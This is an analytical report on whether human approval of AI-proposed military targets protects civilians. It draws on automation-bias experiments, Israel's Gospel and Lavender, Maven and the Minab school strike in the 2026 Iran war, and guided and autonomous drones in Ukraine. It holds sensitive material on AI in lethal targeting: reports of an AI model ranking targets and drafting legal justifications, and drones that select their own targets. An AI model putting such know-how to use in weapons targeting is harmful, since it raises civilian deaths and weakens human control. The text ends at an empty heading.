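In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions, saw an AI's answer and then saw its explanation. They knew the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time in the past. Participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation, yet the explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on the study's scale. If the AI was as accurate during the study as it had been before, they would have done much better by copying its answer every time.

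*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations in decisions about parole. People agreed with the AI in 58.9 per cent of cases without explanations and 56.6 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how well people tell good advice from bad by looking at cases in which the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. Among people who had used AI before and saw an explanation in words, 51.1 per cent switched when the AI was right and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong. They could tell the difference to some extent, but they still accepted more than a third of the wrong suggestions.

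The software's confidence score can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their decisions was about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI displayed high certainty and 5.6 when it displayed less, while explanations made no difference. Displaying a score helps only if it is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten of the objects the software labels with 90 per cent confidence are labelled correctly. An enemy who disguises a bus as a launcher will try to make the software mislabel it with high confidence.

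### What different reviewers let through

The experiments do not provide a catch rate that a command could apply to its own staff, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and compare three reviewers.

| | Wrong proposals rejected | Right proposals rejected | Strikes | Wrong strikes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
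| Careful reviewer | 50 | 45 | 905 | 50 | 5.5% |
| Hurried reviewer | 10 | 9 | 981 | 90 | 9.2% |
| Suspicious reviewer | 30 | 270 | 700 | 70 | 10% |

The careful reviewer rejects 50 per cent of the wrong proposals and 5 per cent of the right ones. That is roughly as good as the very experienced radiologists, who were correct 45 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. The hurried reviewer also approves every strike that goes ahead, but he rejects only 10 per cent of the wrong proposals and 1 per cent of the right ones.

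The suspicious reviewer distrusts the software but can't tell its good proposals from its bad ones, so she rejects 30 per cent of both. She prevents more wrong strikes than the hurried reviewer only because she rejects more proposals. For each wrong strike she prevents, she also rejects nine real targets, while the other two reviewers reject slightly less than one. Most commanders would not tolerate this for long. An inspector who judged reviewers by how often they said no would rank her first, although the strikes she approves are wrong as often as if nobody had checked them.

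Better software can also make the reviewer less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. If the software improved until only 20 proposals in 1,000 were wrong, and the careful reviewer relaxed until she caught only a tenth of them, 18 of the 988 approved strikes would be wrong. That error rate of 1.8 per cent would be much lower than before, but without her it would have been 2 per cent. Advocates of autonomy could reasonably ask what she contributed, and supporters of human approval would have to point to the unusual cases in which she still made a difference.

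### How long each decision gets

At 1,000 targets a day, one reviewer working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each target, and twenty would have about 29 minutes. If the twenty worked in three shifts, about seven would be on duty at a time, with ten minutes for each target. If half the proposals arrived during the four busiest hours, they would have less than three and a half minutes for each during those hours. The 18th Airborne Corps's whole Maven team also had twenty people, and some of them presumably had other work to do.

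An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who must judge AI recommendations "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". In that time an officer could check a second video feed for the ends of launch tubes, but she probably could not find out when the file on a building was last updated, or phone the unit that reported the target and wait for someone to answer.

Researchers have largely not measured how much a few extra minutes help. In the survey of 9,000 people, harder rounds increased switching by about three percentage points, but those rounds could combine less time with a more obscured aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. Forced delays, which would stop an officer from pressing "approve" until a minute or two had passed, are largely untested in targeting. A delay would give her time to check, but she could spend it looking at the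 same label.

An experiment on AI reviewers suggests why checking the evidence matters more than pausing for approval. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that checked company briefs, some with planted errors, and could look up a limited number of lines in the original financial statements. It caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. The paper cautions that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people, who tire and get distracted, but a human reviewer who can see only the software's summary faces the same difficulty.

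### Errors that pass both checks

Checking the software's proposal against another source does not help if that source contains the same mistake. Suppose a building was a barracks ten years ago and is now a clinic, but the database still lists it as a barracks. The software proposes it as a target, and the reviewer checks the file, sees "barracks", and approves. She followed the procedure and had no evidence that should have led her to refuse, so this isn't automation bias, and training her to distrust the software would not have prevented the strike. Fecteau suspects that outdated intelligence also led to the strike on the school in Minab.

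If 40 of the 100 wrong proposals came from an outdated database that both the software and the reviewer relied on, the careful reviewer would catch half of the other 60 and none of the 40. That would leave 70 wrong strikes out of 925, or 7.6 per cent instead of 5.5. Even if she caught all 60 of the others, 40 wrong strikes would remain.

The West Point measure does not count such cases. A cadet who mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and then heard the AI make the same mistake, kept his answer and was not counted as biased.

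A useful check therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a photograph taken that morning or a person who recently walked past the building. A second document is not enough, since an analyst may have copied it from the first. This is another reason to show the source and date of each piece of evidence on the screen.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a case in which a person catches the software's mistake. A security system flags a man as a threat, but a person looks at the video and sees that he is unarmed, so he is not harmed. The reviewer doesn't need to know why the software went wrong, because the footage shows whether the man has a weapon. It is much harder to tell by looking whether an unarmed man is a commander, or how many people are asleep in a building.

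### Changing the training, the screen and the orders

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation, and recommend remedies for each.

The evidence favours having users practise the task itself and gain enough experience with their particular system to know where it fails. Wood and Rebera put more weight on character and trained intuition, which they think capture things that no rule can specify. They also think judgement can be used up. If so, an officer who has already assessed 60 easy targets may have little left for the one beside the block of flats, and software that showed her the difficult cases early in the shift might help more than another training course. Ramos's mistake in Afghanistan showed that trained intuition has limits too.

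The screen could hide the software's label until an analyst has recorded her own, as the West Point experiment did. She would then have her own judgement to defend, and the force would have a record of every disagreement. This doubles some of the work, so it makes most sense for targets near civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the best designs push people to question advice and check it independently. It also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely.

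An organisation's habits and orders can undo both kinds of remedy. Patriot crews worked in units where relying on the automated settings was normal. Kahn and colleagues point out that an officer who follows orders to trust an unreliable system is not showing a bias of her own, so the mistake is her commander's.

A command could also measure its catch rate by planting false targets in the queue and counting how many its reviewers reject. The false proposals would have to look real, and the command would need a reliable way to keep them from reaching a weapon. The test would also have to include errors in the files themselves, or it would overstate the catch rate. It is easier to run in an exercise, but reviewers there have more time and know that nobody will die, so the rate would probably be higher than in a war.

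## Does approval limit civilian harm when strikes are many?

In Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026, people approved large numbers of targets that software had helped to find. Neither Israel nor the United States has published how many proposed targets its reviewers rejected, so the evidence comes from official target counts, casualty records, leaks and a few strikes that investigators have reconstructed.

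Civilians can die when a force hits the wrong target and also when it hits the right one. Let *N* be the number of strikes per day and *w* the share that hit wrong targets. Let *a* be the average number of civilians killed by a strike on a wrong target, and *b* the average for a right one. Daily civilian deaths are then *N*(*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*). A reviewer who catches mistakes lowers *w*. Orders about how many bystanders an attack may kill largely determine *b*, and faster software raises *N*. Daily civilian deaths can therefore rise with the number of strikes even when the reviewer does her job well.

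### What the Gospel and Lavender reportedly did

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet whose sources were mainly anonymous intelligence officers. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. According to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), the magazine found that at earlier rates of 100 to 200 targets a day, the Israeli air force had run out of targets worth hitting. With the Gospel it could keep going. Israel announced 11,000 targets in the first 23 days of the Gaza war, an average of about 478 a day. (Airwars is a British group that records civilian harm in war.)

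Yuval Abraham interviewed six officers for +972's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said the Lavender program used surveillance data to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Other software alerted officers when a marked man went home, and the air force often bombed him there at night, with his family.

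The officers said that a reviewer usually spent about twenty seconds on each name, mostly to make sure it belonged to a man. They also said that the army had adopted the list after checking a few hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them right, so it expected about one in ten to be wrong. In the first weeks, they said, preset allowances let an officer accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a low-ranking militant, and on occasion more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

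The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the legal definition. It also denied carrying out strikes that it expected to cause excessive harm to civilians.

At twenty seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Such a check would reveal that a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not that he had passed it to his brother, or that the target was a civil-defence worker whose calls resembled a militant's. The twenty seconds may not cover the whole process, though. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the army's rules had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that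 the army cut this to one when the war began. Finding even one would usually take longer than twenty seconds, although the officer who gave the final approval might have spent no longer than that reading it. The Post's sources also described troops who attacked without any confirmation. Practice probably differed between units, so twenty seconds is a poor guide to the average.

The 10 per cent figure depends on whom the army counts as a militant, and it leaves out bombs that fell on a house after the targeted man had left.

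### Mistakes and permissions

Discussions of Gaza often fail to distinguish the software's mistakes from the permissions commanders gave. In a hypothetical example, a force carries out 1,000 strikes on men in their homes. A tenth of the men are not militants, and each strike kills three bystanders on average. The strikes kill 3,000 bystanders and 100 misidentified men. A reviewer who caught every misidentification would stop 100 strikes, saving those men and 300 bystanders, but 2,700 bystanders would still die. If commanders instead carried out all 1,000 strikes from the same faulty list but limited bystander deaths to an average of one for every two strikes, 600 civilians would die, including the 100 misidentified men.

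The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order on the first day of the war in Gaza let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, far more than had been usual. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October, but said it kept to the law. An officer who approved the bombing of a correctly identified man, knowing that a dozen of the man's relatives were at home, was using the authority his superiors had given him, not showing automation bias.

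Targeting software can multiply the harm done under a civilian casualty allowance by supplying more targets. An allowance of 20 civilians per strike does far more damage if a program supplies thousands of men to whom it applies than if the army knows of only 50. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues that the law is badly equipped for this because it weighs civilian harm strike by strike. Hehir (2026) points out in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that a thousand attacks in a day could each be lawful and together kill thousands of people. A reviewer who sees one proposal at a time likewise has no chance to object to the total.

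### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets among them, together less than two-fifths of the total. Some reports call the 13,000 "strikes", but hitting one target may take several strikes, and each strike may use several bombs.

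The pace of strikes was very uneven. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, took three more days to pass 2,000, and averaged 342 a day over the 38 days. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't give the earlier figure. The US military said the first day used roughly double the firepower of the first day of the 2003 Iraq war. Both could be right, because more precise weapons can hit more targets with the same firepower, but then Maven would explain only part of the increase.

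Pentagon officials describe Maven's role in general terms. Stanley told a conference that the operation had "leveraged" it to strike the 13,000 targets, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, and a spokesperson reported that classified use rose 89 per cent in a month. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Klare writes that after an attack the system could review the damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. An officer who receives a target and the legal case for it from the same program has only one source for both, even if they look independent.

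Maven probably did not discover most of the first day's targets. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that Central Command keeps a list of fixed sites in Iran, which American analysts have compiled over decades and military lawyers examine. AI is mainly useful for finding unknown or moving targets. Dorsey also told the Financial Times, as reported in Mail.ru's *США за четыре дня операции против Ирана нанесли 2 тыс. ударов*, that planners may have chosen many sites long before the war, but she did not rule out that software generated some quickly. The Pentagon has not published a breakdown of how the targets were identified.

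Striking a long-prepared target can be safer for civilians because staff have had years to study it, but it can also be more dangerous because the study may be years old.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The first exploded on the lower floor. The second hit the upper floor, where children had moved, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building, so they did not hit it by missing a naval base next door.

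The site had once belonged to that base, which the Revolutionary Guard's navy runs. Military Times reports that Amnesty International dated the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed that entry into Maven with the other candidates, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day.

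Several people then had a chance to stop the attack. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for computer vision to compare new satellite pictures with old ones if something seems odd. It is unclear whether anyone did. A reviewer who had only the outdated file and a current picture of some buildings would have had little reason to ask. The demand for an overwhelming first day had also shortened the time for finalising the target list, and work on lists that used to take hours took minutes in Maven.

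No published account describes the software mistaking a school for a barracks. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed people. Months later, officials describing the Pentagon inquiry also blamed old data, but added that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

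If the officials are right, AI contributed by making staff less careful, and they took the absence of a warning as a sign that a person or a system had checked. Experienced pilots also made this kind of omission. Extra approvers offer little protection against it, since each can make the same assumption. Palantir has since built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. An unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers.

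The Pentagon had also dismissed most of the people whose job was to look for civilians. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to map the people living near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Hegseth cut several of these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's went from ten to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site. If Central Command's remaining specialist had reviewed all 13,000 targets over the 38 days, working twelve hours a day, she would have had about two minutes for each, whereas the old team would have had twenty-one. Officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school, but someone who was not also trying to fill a target list would at least have considered who was inside.

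The UN mission gave a different account. It found that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The two accounts may be compatible, since an old file could misdescribe a building and a new report could still give a reason to bomb it that day. The mission judged the attack reckless and indiscriminate, and therefore a war crime. It reached the same judgement about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, a city that Central Command denies having struck that day. But the mission needed only "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than a criminal court would require. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times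 without getting an answer. It therefore had to infer much of what American staff knew from how obvious it was that the site was a school.

By 6 March, American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible for the strike on the Iranian girls' school, two officials told Stewart and Ali in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections. Draft language in both chambers of Congress would force its release.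 As of 22 November, the Pentagon still had not said what caused the strike, according to 72news.ru, a Russian site that relayed an article in The Atlantic.

The death tolls vary with who counted and when:

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, early March | 150 students | 150 | Stewart and Ali |
| The prosecutor in Minab | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
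| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| UN and Iranian officials, March | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 | Military Times |
| Iranian health officials and state media, early March | At least 175 | "Dozens" | Airwars |
| The Iranian government, March | 168 to 180 | Mostly girls aged 7 to 12 | Fox News |

The prosecutor's figure and the independent count are the most detailed, and they nearly agree. The United States has not confirmed any of the totals.

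### A student in Iraq, and a missing record

In February 2024 an American airstrike in al-Qaim, in western Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes used AI for targeting. The US military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake, and American officials sent a letter of condolence. From these statements, Airwars (2026) and The Independent concluded that he appeared to be the first civilian the United States had officially accepted killing in an AI-assisted strike.

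Central Command told reporters that it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped with this strike, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

The case is weak evidence that AI makes mistakes, because the software and the officers may have identified the target correctly and al-Rawi may have been too close to it. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records a statement by American forces that a secondary explosion did some of the damage. The same entry notes that most sources described al-Rawi as a civilian, while one listed him among a militia's dead.

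The missing record matters more, because a command that cannot tell which of its strikes used AI cannot compare how often those strikes and others killed civilians, or find out whether reviewers caught the software's errors. Yet in 2026 the Pentagon announced that Maven had helped it strike 13,000 targets. Perhaps it now keeps better records than in 2024. Or by "leveraged" it may mean only that staff had the program open while they planned. That would be consistent with the earlier "no way of knowing", but neither statement would help anyone learn from a particular death.

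### Earlier campaigns

Airwars compared the opening of the Iran war with earlier bombing campaigns, using numbers that armed forces announced. The daily rates for Yemen and the campaign against Islamic State are calculated from Airwars's totals and rounded.

| Campaign | Targets announced | Period | Targets a day | Civilian deaths recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Israel in Iran, 2026 | About 4,000 | First four days | About 1,000 | More than 1,100 |
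| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | 11,000 | First 23 days | 478 | More than 6,000 in the first month |
| Israel in Lebanon, 2024 | 1,600 | First day | 1,600 | At least 271 |
| Israel in Iran, 2025 | 900 | 12 days | 75 | More than 200 |
| US in Yemen, 2025 | More than 1,000 | 52 days | About 20 | At least 258 |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | Just over 3,000 | First six months | About 17 | Not given |

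One rough way to compare campaigns is to divide civilian deaths by targets. In Yemen, at about 20 targets a day, roughly one civilian died for every four targets. In Iran in 2026, the pace was fifty times higher and the ratio was about the same. A defender of fast targeting could say that speed did not make the average strike deadlier, and a critic could reply that the same ratio means fifty times as many civilian deaths a day.

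Neither should rely on the ratio, because a few very deadly strikes dominate it. The United States has accepted killing more than 140 civilians in two of its attacks in Yemen, more than half of the minimum that Airwars recorded for the whole campaign (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). Deaths at the school in Minab make up about a seventh of the early deaths in Iran. The counts also come from different sources. HRANA, an Iranian rights group, supplied the total for Iran in 2026, while Airwars documented the others. The target numbers are uncertain too. The Israeli share of the Iranian targets is an estimate, and for the campaign against Islamic State, Dorsey puts the first six months at about 2,000 targets, not 3,000.

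The main difficulty, which better counts would not solve, is that the campaigns are hard to compare. They differed in how many people lived near the targets, what the targets were, which weapons the attackers used, how good their intelligence was and how much civilian harm their orders allowed. Any of these could outweigh the effect of software. As far as anyone knows, people approved targets in all of the campaigns, so none can show what happens without approval. At most, the table could help readers compare different ways of approving targets, if the armed forces published how long reviewers took and how often they refused.

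A comparison within one country might be more informative. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the American military began using Maven there, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. This contradicts, or at least does not support, the common claim that AI has made targeting more accurate. But it does not show that Maven caused the rise. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, a summary of the same reporting, notes that changes in American policy also contributed.

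The Syrian case in that summary bears more directly on approval. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends. A ground commander called in an attack that killed the two friends. The worker lost his right arm, and the US military rejected his claim. A person made the decision to attack, as the rules required, but he had to make it during the raid, and nobody has published what he could see.

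### What each view can claim

Those who expect approval to last can point out that it remained in place at the highest rates of attack that either country has announced. The use of Maven also grew quickly while the Pentagon kept a person in charge of each strike, so approval did not hinder adoption. They have less evidence that it protected civilians. Stanley argues that people and machines together make fewer mistakes because each can check the other. At Minab, the staff apparently thought the machine was checking their work, while its maker thought checking was the staff's job.

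These campaigns give only indirect support to the prediction that combat will lead militaries to abandon human approval. Neither Israel nor the United States is known to have dropped the requirement. But the wars hardly tested the prediction, because both countries controlled the air for most of the fighting and neither depended on swarms or on drones that had lost contact with their operators. Israel reportedly went from requiring two confirming pieces of intelligence to requiring one, which is the kind of weakening that people who make this prediction have in mind. Officers still had to approve strikes, but those under pressure had less to do before approving them.

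The view that approval is often nominal fits the record better than the other two views do. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, holds a version of it. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, she accepts that old intelligence rather than AI probably led to the strike on the school, and her argument does not depend on the software having failed. A rule that required evidence to carry a date, and required a second source independent of the database, would have directly addressed what went wrong at Minab. The analyst's note from 2019 and the school's own website were both available.

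Minab was one target among 13,000, and people studied it because the result was so terrible, so it cannot show how often reviewers approved proposals with little scrutiny or how many schools they spared. Rules about time and evidence would also leave part of the problem in Gaza unsolved. An officer with an hour to decide, three good sources and a correctly identified militant could still approve a strike that she expected to kill twenty of his neighbours, if her orders allowed that many.

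## Can approval survive jamming and large numbers of weapons?

In Gaza and Iran, officers approved targets from headquarters, and the enemy could not cut the links between those headquarters and the weapons. But in Ukraine, each side's jamming regularly cuts the links between the other's pilots and their drones, and both sides build drones by the million. If combat makes human approval impractical, the signs should appear in Ukraine first.

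### How jamming cuts the pilot off

A small attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back. A jammer fills the same frequencies with noise, so the pilot loses the video or the drone stops receiving commands. An ordinary drone then usually misses or crashes.

The pilot's link to the weapon often fails close to the target, where jamming is strongest and the pilot most needs to see. Jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment, but by late 2024 they were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

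Terminal guidance avoids this problem by letting the drone finish the attack without the pilot. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen, then marks it. Software finds the marked object in each new camera image and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex, who attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said he could not have hit it without the software.

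VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes another attack. Reconnaissance drones had detected signs that a Russian drone crew was moving into abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but jamming brought both down. A third pilot, Lipa, then flew a semi-autonomous drone called the Bumblebee. His navigator compared the camera's view of a warehouse with a digital map and confirmed the target. Lipa locked on to it and handed control to the software. The drone lost contact near the ground but hit the outer wall. It is not clear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

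This was single-target approval, since two people had checked a particular building before the drone dived. Terminal guidance used this way makes it easier to keep human approval, because without it a commander facing heavy jamming would have to either lose most of the drones or let them look for targets themselves.

### What the pilot can no longer stop

The drawback is that the pilot approves the attack earlier and cannot withdraw approval once the link has failed. How much earlier depends on how far away the software can lock on to a target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the recognition range at about 1 kilometre on average in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, compared with 300 metres previously. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes one package that guides a drone over the last 500 metres.

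These distances translate into time as follows, if a drone flies at 25 metres a second and someone nearby walks at an ordinary pace.

| Distance left when the pilot locks on | Longest time without control | How far someone can walk in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 12 seconds | 17 metres |
| 500 metres | 20 seconds | 28 metres |
| 1 kilometre | 40 seconds | 56 metres |
| 2 kilometres | 80 seconds | 112 metres |

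Better software can therefore lengthen the period in which nobody can call off the attack. In the example of the truck beside the block of flats, the drone's operator held fire because two people came out and stopped beside the cab. If he had locked on from a kilometre away and then lost the link, the drone would have hit the truck with them next to it. Software that follows a truck doesn't detect people beside it or break off the attack unless engineers have trained it to do both.

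Gunners can't recall an artillery shell either, and armies have always accepted that. But a shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed it, whereas a guided drone follows its target. If the truck drives off and stops beside a bus queue, the drone follows it there, even though the officer estimated civilian harm for a different place. The drone is sometimes safer for civilians, because a shell will land on the original spot even if the truck has gone and a family has parked there.

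The pilot's mark may also be less exact than "locking on" suggests. Mex said his software was trained to recognise cars and motorcycles, and would adjust to a car if he set his mark from two or three kilometres out. This corrects a small error by the pilot when there is one car on the road, but the software might select the wrong car if two are close together.

### Hit rates and who reports them

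CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, reports that software able to fly a drone to its target raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Units can then often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a unit needs about seven drones per hit on average at a 15 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

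The same paper describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits only if the starting rate was about 20 per cent. Starting from 10 per cent, it would be seven- or eightfold. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units were hitting their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. He predicted a rate of about 80 per cent with AI, which would be less than three times the rate of most units.

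The 80 per cent figure was published as a forecast before CSIS reported a similar one, and CSIS's sources include people who make or buy these systems. They may well be right that guidance helps, given how many drones jamming brings down. But nobody has published the counts behind the rates, or shown that pilots used guided and unguided drones against similar targets. Hunder's industry sources say the software often still needs improvement and its performance depends on conditions.

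What counts as a successful strike also matters for civilians. CSIS notes that precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a specific point. Beside a block of flats, a few metres may decide who is killed. The reported hit rates don't show where the misses landed, and there is no published comparison of civilian deaths from guided and hand-flown drones.

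### How common the guidance has become

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Hunder reports that by November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), large-scale use on short-range drones began in 2025. In 2026 it spread to fixed-wing drones that attack supply lines up to about 150 miles behind the front.

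Guided drones appear to be a small share of the total, so "everywhere" is an exaggeration. A Pentagon official expected Ukraine to build 6 to 7 million small attack drones in 2026, according to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*. Even 100,000 guided ones would be less than 2 per cent of that. McAuliffe, a weapons expert, says reliable numbers are unavailable but reports suggest that a small percentage are guided. VTC News says fully human-flown drones remain numerous and cause most of the casualties.

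Most of the known growth is in weapons for which a person still picks the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that such drones still needed an operator for tasks like identifying a target, and generally needed some communication. According to the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian regiment told Business Insider that many drones can continue to a target after losing contact. Human approval has helped the adoption of these weapons because a pilot already has to find the target, so the army can add the software without changing who decides.

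### Drones that look for their own targets

If a drone arrives in an area and looks for a truck, rather than continuing towards a marked one, a person has approved at most a class of targets. It is often hard to tell from public reports which of the two a drone is doing.

Ukraine uses the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone, against Russian supply routes. A weapons expert quoted by Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards "a rough target area" over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them. Dnes.bg describes a Hornet that stays in touch with its operator by satellite and uses target lock if the connection drops. Both accounts may be true, on different missions. The difference matters because civilians also drive on supply roads, and their vans look much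 like military ones. Axe's article shows a Hornet about to strike a Russian van.

Ukraine says that a human must make any decision to strike. But its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country was testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets by themselves. These drones are not in mass production, according to McAuliffe. The rule is hard to apply because Ukrainian law and policy had no definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS studied them. For example, a commander could say that he made the decision to strike when he launched the drones.

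The earlier Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut may be weaker evidence than it first appears. iDNES.cz's *AI drony samy určí, kdo zemře* reports that the drones flew three to five kilometres to the front and then switched to a mode in which AI finds and strikes targets. But McAuliffe cites reports that engineers had pre-programmed the drones, so the software may not have selected any targets.

The physical evidence is stronger for Russia, which began using V2U drones in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts recovered some of them and found an Nvidia computer that ran AI software. Versions from late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator. On 3 July 2026, a Ukrainian specialist known as "Flash" warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of its Molniya drone on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to DSnews. Three days later, one of these drones killed three people near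 a petrol station there.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the New York Times' investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think software chose the target. The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Molniya wreckage had cameras but no antennas for an operator. The experts also read unencrypted data on the drone's computer, including pictures of the terrain and code that showed what the drone had learned to recognise. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* rightly points out that a missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone could follow a programmed route. The code is therefore the most important evidence. Ukrainian officials showed reporters similar computers in two other drones, but the article had no picture of the one that killed people.

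A person apparently chose the petrol station, and the software was to choose what to hit there, probably a propane tank. Whether a person selected the target therefore depends on whether the target was the station or the tank, though the answer would have made little difference to the three people who died. A pilot who was still connected might have steered round the building that the drone failed to get past, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. But someone had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, so it is hard to believe that the pilot would have used a last look to spare the people beside it.

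### Keeping the person connected

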